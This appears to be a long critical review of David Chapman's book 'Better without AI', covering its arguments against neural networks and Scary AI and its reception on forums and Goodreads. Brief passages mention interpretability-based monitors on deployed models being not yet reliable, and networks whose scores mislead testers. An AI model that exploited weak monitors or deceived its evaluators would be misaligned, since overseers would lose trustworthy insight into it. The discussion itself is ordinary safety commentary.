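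Nobody has yet found a replacement for backpropagation. The online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience treats it as "essentially an open-and-shut case" that backpropagation is the only learning mechanism so far to have produced powerful general results. Researchers have proposed many ways to simplify or approximate it, but none has displaced gradient descent in practice. A better method may still be possible, but Chapman is recommending that people replace the one technique that works with something they would still have to invent.

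### Progress without AI

People who want more powerful AI often hope it might cure diseases. Chapman devotes the book's fourth chapter to this hope, and answers that AI may be unnecessary for rapid scientific progress, or even irrelevant to it.

He first questions the assumption that more intelligence means faster science. In Fluidity's reading *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024), he says that discussions of transformative AI depend on unstated models of science and intelligence, and that "it matters if those models are wrong". One way to start working out what a superintelligent machine would do for science is to find out how the best human scientists succeed. A machine that thinks harder than they do should help a great deal if they succeed mainly by outthinking their colleagues, but it is less clear what it would add if they succeed through good taste in problems, skill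 at the laboratory bench or the company they keep. Chapman had long leaned towards the second explanation. His dancing robot was to learn by apprenticeship, and in the 2018 essay he guessed that the best AI laboratories also used apprenticeship to teach their students to deal with messy problems.

Scientific progress requires experiments, and Chapman thinks the proposals for AI to speed it up by automating them are mistaken. In medicine, for example, a trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, however clever its designer is. He makes an exception for "narrow" systems specialised for particular technical tasks, which he considers probably feasible, useful and safe. He says people should build these instead of Scary AI.

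His alternative is to reform the way people do science. He claims we already know how to speed it up dramatically, by no longer obstructing it. He also proposes studying what exceptional scientists do differently, to see whether others can learn it, and encouraging "scenius", the genius of a group. Chapman argues that great breakthroughs have depended on uncommon social circles and their practices. That is plausible as history, and his proposal is less dangerous than Scary AI. But it is no more specific than the promises he criticises, because it doesn't explain how to create such a circle.

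### How the claims have held up

Chapman's doubts about reliability do not rule out large benefits, because an error-prone system can be extremely useful wherever a quick and reliable test catches its mistakes. This comes close to the explanation of how AI could speed up a science that Chapman said was missing, but it works best in mathematics, where the test is a computation. If an AI writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, a mathematician can trust the proof without trusting the AI. In most other sciences the test is an experiment, so his argument about experiments still applies. No such test exists for whether a recommender is good for a country.

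People may not understand a result even when it passes its test. In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Georgescu says she once all but evangelised for AI in research, before her view changed. She still expects it to be fantastically useful but points out that discovery is not the same as understanding.

The evidence on whether neural networks can be understood is mixed, and mostly uncomfortable for AI developers. The AI company Anthropic has an interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. The team's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), by Jack Lindsey, announces a shift away from explaining networks fully and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses tools that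 do this as the basis for monitors on systems in public use. Lindsey's team says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Chapman was therefore right that people would deploy these systems long before they understood them. He was also right to ask for run-time understanding that bears on particular risks, which is roughly what the monitors are for. But a verbal description of what a network is doing falls short of the step-by-step account he wanted. "Neglected" no longer describes the research well, since a leading developer has a team working on it, but this hardly helps the case for carrying on. Chapman took the image classifiers as proof that people can understand neural networks properly. If serious effort on larger models has not produced that understanding, his remedy is harder than he made it sound.

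Chapman would drop his demand for a shutdown if people found a specific path to a good outcome and had some confidence in it. A great benefit in one science would not meet that condition, because it is not a path past the disasters he describes elsewhere, and Lindsey's update gives little ground for confidence. Chapman doesn't say how specific the path must be or how confident people should feel, so it is hard to know what would be enough. On the front page of *Meaningness*, he writes that promises of an AI utopia "lack any specific substance", and that people can probably get AI's "hypothetical benefits" without the risks. He can still defend the first statement, but the word "hypothetical" fits poorly with his own 2018 essay, in which he credited AI research with many of the most important advances in software and judged it well worth the money.

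## How did readers receive the book?

Few people have written publicly about *Better without AI*. The response consists mainly of two forum threads, ten ratings on a review site and a few recommendations. Press reviews, scholarly citations and interviews about the book are hard to find. Bram and Marick talked to Chapman, but about his earlier ideas.

By October 2025, nearly two years after the paperback came out, ten people had rated Chapman's book on the book review site Goodreads. Their ratings average four stars out of five, but one more one-star rating would lower that to about 3.7. Three readers also wrote reviews. The most positive reviewer wrote that the book had changed their thinking about the threat of AI more than any other they had read in 20 years.

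Matt Arnold has probably done the most to spread the book, by reading it and its technical companion aloud on Fluidity. *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024) covers the second half of a single chapter in 28 minutes. In *"Better without AI" by David Chapman*, Shetty (2024) proposed a session on the book, hoping to attract executives, compliance officers and policymakers as well as engineers, but nobody commented on the proposal. Chapman wants governments, funders and computer professionals to act, so the lack of any visible response from them matters more than the star ratings.

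The people who left comments are a self-selected minority of readers, so their comments can't show how many readers agreed with Chapman. They also can't show whether anyone installed an ad blocker on his advice, or what specialists in recommender systems or political violence would think. The comments can still show which passages provoke people and which objections come to mind first, and an objection can be good even if only one person makes it.

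### Readers who fear extinction

The first thread began in 2023 on a web forum where many members worry that AI could cause human extinction. It drew thirteen comments.

The reviewer who wrote at greatest length most liked the book's proposal to apply consumer protection to AI. Governments would tighten the rules on collecting data and treat machine-generated content as a hazard. Companies that supplied it would face legal penalties and public disapproval, much like those that put carcinogens in their products. The reviewer thought that people worried about AI had overlooked this approach, which has worked for other products. It is also open to people without the skills for alignment theory, the abstract work on how to give AI the aims its makers intend.

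Part of this approach already exists. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sued the data broker Kochava in a case the book links to. The comparison with carcinogens is harder to apply, because a regulator can measure what a chemical does to the person who swallows it, while the worst harm in Chapman's scenario comes later, through failing institutions, and may fall on people who never used the app.

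The same reviewer thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss alignment theory as abstract and implausible, though doing so might win over readers who are put off by extreme predictions. Chapman's introduction partly answers this criticism, since he writes that it would be a mistake to dismiss AI safety's concerns as improbable. But he also writes that neither AI ethics nor AI safety "has done much to propose plausibly effective interventions". Readers who know both fields would want him to support that judgement by going through their proposals one by one.

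The reviewer and Chapman are closer on the extreme stories. The reviewer shared Chapman's doubts about the microscopic machines and thought an AI-designed virus was the best substitute. The reviewer suspected that even a virus would leave survivors, though it would cause mass suffering, which makes it a moderate apocalypse in Chapman's terms.

Another member was not fully convinced by the recommender scenario but had moved fairly strongly towards it. This reader found a different scenario absurd, then learned from the next chapter that Chapman had intended it to be. The account is one of the few reports of the book changing anyone's mind, and this reader already liked Chapman's writing.

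A third member accepted that AI might make decisions nobody understands, but pointed out that most people already don't understand many government decisions. Chapman's warning goes further, because in his introduction governments take actions that "make no sense to their own leaders". An official may still be able to explain and correct a decision the public can't follow, but nobody can do so if the officials can't follow it either.

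Several members doubted that people could stop AI. One expected a ban only after AI had caused a huge disaster short of extinction. Such a disaster would at least serve as a warning to someone who mainly fears extinction, but Chapman wants to prevent the disaster itself, so he needs people to act before it happens. Another member suggested treaties like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, but worried that somebody would invent a technology the treaties didn't cover, and that monitoring would be too complex.

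One commenter argued that each developer does best by racing ahead, and another asked how that could be rational if AI is very likely to kill the developer too. That is a good question if the danger is extinction, but racing makes more sense in Chapman's scenarios, where a company can profit from a feed for years while most of the damage falls on other people.

The book partly answers the racing problem. Its plan to give AI a bad name, summarised in the notes to *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* (2024), wouldn't require rivals to agree on anything, because each advertising company would have its own reason to stop funding the research. Companies that make their money selling AI would have no such reason, but consumer protection law could help there. It applies to every company that sells in a country, so obeying it doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage in that market.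 It would not stop a developer from racing ahead elsewhere.

### Readers who already distrusted AI

The other thread followed chavenet's post on MetaFilter in January 2025. All 21 comments arrived within a day, the first after six minutes, so the post probably led few of the commenters to read the 216-page book before they replied. One was still working through it slowly. Another asked for examples of moderate apocalypses, and the closest anyone came to answering was to suggest, in a later comment, which chapter to skim.

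In the most favourited comment, a reader welcomed the book's "thoughtful measured takes". Another commenter joked that many MetaFilter members already do their part to mistrust AI and give it a bad name. Praise from such readers is poor evidence that the book can persuade anyone. Their criticism is more informative because they were inclined to take Chapman's side.

A commenter called Anonymous Function agreed that AI is causing harm and accepted much of the argument, but found the book very strange. One complaint was that Chapman stretches the word "AI" to cover search engines, product recommendations, web advertising, corporate behaviour and various social ills. Chapman has a reason for some of this, since he defines Scary AI by unchecked power. A system that decides what much of a country reads therefore belongs in the book even if it is nothing like a mind. The breadth is a bigger problem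 for his remedy. To shut AI down, people need to know whether it includes a bookshop's recommendations, and his exception for "narrow" technical systems doesn't make that clear.

Anonymous Function also disliked the scare quotes and invented names, especially "Mooglebook". The name is useful because it lets the scenario describe what several companies do without making any one of them the villain. Brigitte Gemme, a Goodreads reviewer, adopted the name and wanted to change it to "Amooglebook" to include Amazon. But she found the style a bit impetuous and Chapman a bit pompous, and thought a long article could have presented his main message more sharply. She may be right about the length, since the notes to *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* sum up two chapters in five sentences.

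Another complaint was that *Gradient Dissent* ascribes "deceptive cunning" to mathematics. Chapman thinks that mental features depend on the observer, so he could reply that a network is deceptive if its scores mislead the people testing it. But the word "cunning" invites a mistake he complained about in his 2018 essay, where he said that words such as "knowledge" had led GOFAI researchers to see more in their programs than was there.

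Two readers thought the book misjudged the technology, but in opposite directions. In the blurb, Chapman points to ChatGPT as a sign that powerful AI has arrived. On MetaFilter, the user ftrtts wanted him to qualify that claim, and called the technology "an impressive demo" that was less powerful than its promoters said. Timon Ruban, who reviewed the paperback on Goodreads less than four months after it came out, thought that recent advances in language models had already made many of its claims outdated. Progress since then has favoured Ruban's view. The two ideas Ruban liked best don't depend much on how good language models are. The first is that new pools of power are dangerous whoever uses them, and the second is that people should fear the AI that already controls what they read.

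Klangklangston, who thought the recommender scenario took an "overly-online" view of people, also said Chapman's account of ideology seemed deterministic, and called it stupid to claim that AI's artificial ideologies had made capitalism irrelevant. The charge of determinism is too strong, because Chapman asks people to notice which of their convictions came from a feed and to stop acting on them, which would be pointless advice if they had no choice. Capitalism is also relevant to the scenario, which begins with companies trying to earn more from advertising. Another commenter in the thread asked whether the "root evil" in the book was capitalism. Klangklangston's doubts about how Chapman thinks political institutions work are harder to answer, because Chapman explains how hostility spreads much better than he explains how it brings down a state.

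### The charge of resentment

Anonymous Function also questioned Chapman's motives, saying the book read mostly like a polemic by someone "angry that neural nets got popular" instead of whatever he had worked on in the late 1980s. The commenter guessed that the looming dangers of very large networks had made it seem a good time to "spruce up this manifesto".

Much of the material is old. Chapman had published many of his criticisms in 2018, within a framework from his 1990 thesis. Some of the writing is polemical. The notes to Arnold and Chapman's episode list the defects of neural networks and conclude, "In short: they are bad." But neither the reuse of old work nor the rude writing shows that Chapman is resentful.

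Chapman has mostly criticized the work that neural networks displaced, though someone who resented their success might be expected to defend it. He called his own planner almost useless in the real world, rated Pengi well below a competent human player, and dismissed nearly all of GOFAI as false. When he discusses what might replace today's text generators, he links mainly to research on retrieving information from stored documents, which has little to do with his own programs.

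The timing also counts against the charge of bitterness, though less strongly. In 2016, when neural networks had clearly won, Chapman praised their recent successes and said it would be fascinating to find their limits. He called for a shutdown only later, as the systems grew more powerful. This doesn't settle the question, because a bitter man might also get angrier as his rivals prospered. But bitterness doesn't explain why he was so hard on his own work.

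Even if the charge were true, it wouldn't refute the book. Experiments can show whether an image classifier relies on texture, whatever Chapman feels about neural networks. Other people have criticised AI products too. The notes to the same episode link to an article by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan about a "bait and switch" behind AI tools for predicting risk. Chapman's motives matter more where he asks readers to rely on his judgement, such as when he says the unreliability of neural networks can't be fixed.

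### Too close to the rationalists, or too dismissive of them

Klangklangston also grouped Chapman with the rationalists and people close to them, and objected that their arguments often seem convincing until they reach a subject the reader knows well. The rationalists are a loose community of people who try to reason more carefully, and many of those who first worried about extinction from AI belong to it. A footnote citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known rationalist who expects AI to kill everyone, added to Klangklangston's objection.

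On the other forum, one of the rationalists' main meeting places, a reader complained that Chapman was too dismissive of AI safety's theoretical work. The two complaints are compatible, because Chapman draws on rationalist writing, including Scott Alexander's story about divisive statements, but spends most of the book on disasters that the community has mostly neglected. The forum member who had moved towards his view of recommenders called the book "a surprisingly comprehensive synthesis" of rationalist ideas and Chapman's own. Klangklangston had also noticed the book's connection to rationalism, and held it against Chapman.

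Both audiences also doubted Chapman's treatment of probability. Klangklangston thought that he hypes far-fetched risks because he refuses to work out how likely they are. A member of the other forum broadly agreed with his premise but wasn't sure that disasters short of extinction are more likely than very good or very bad outcomes. Chapman answers that the extreme stories require more leaps. But his own account of how advertising could lead to the collapse of a society also has several uncertain steps, and he doesn't estimate the chance of any of them.
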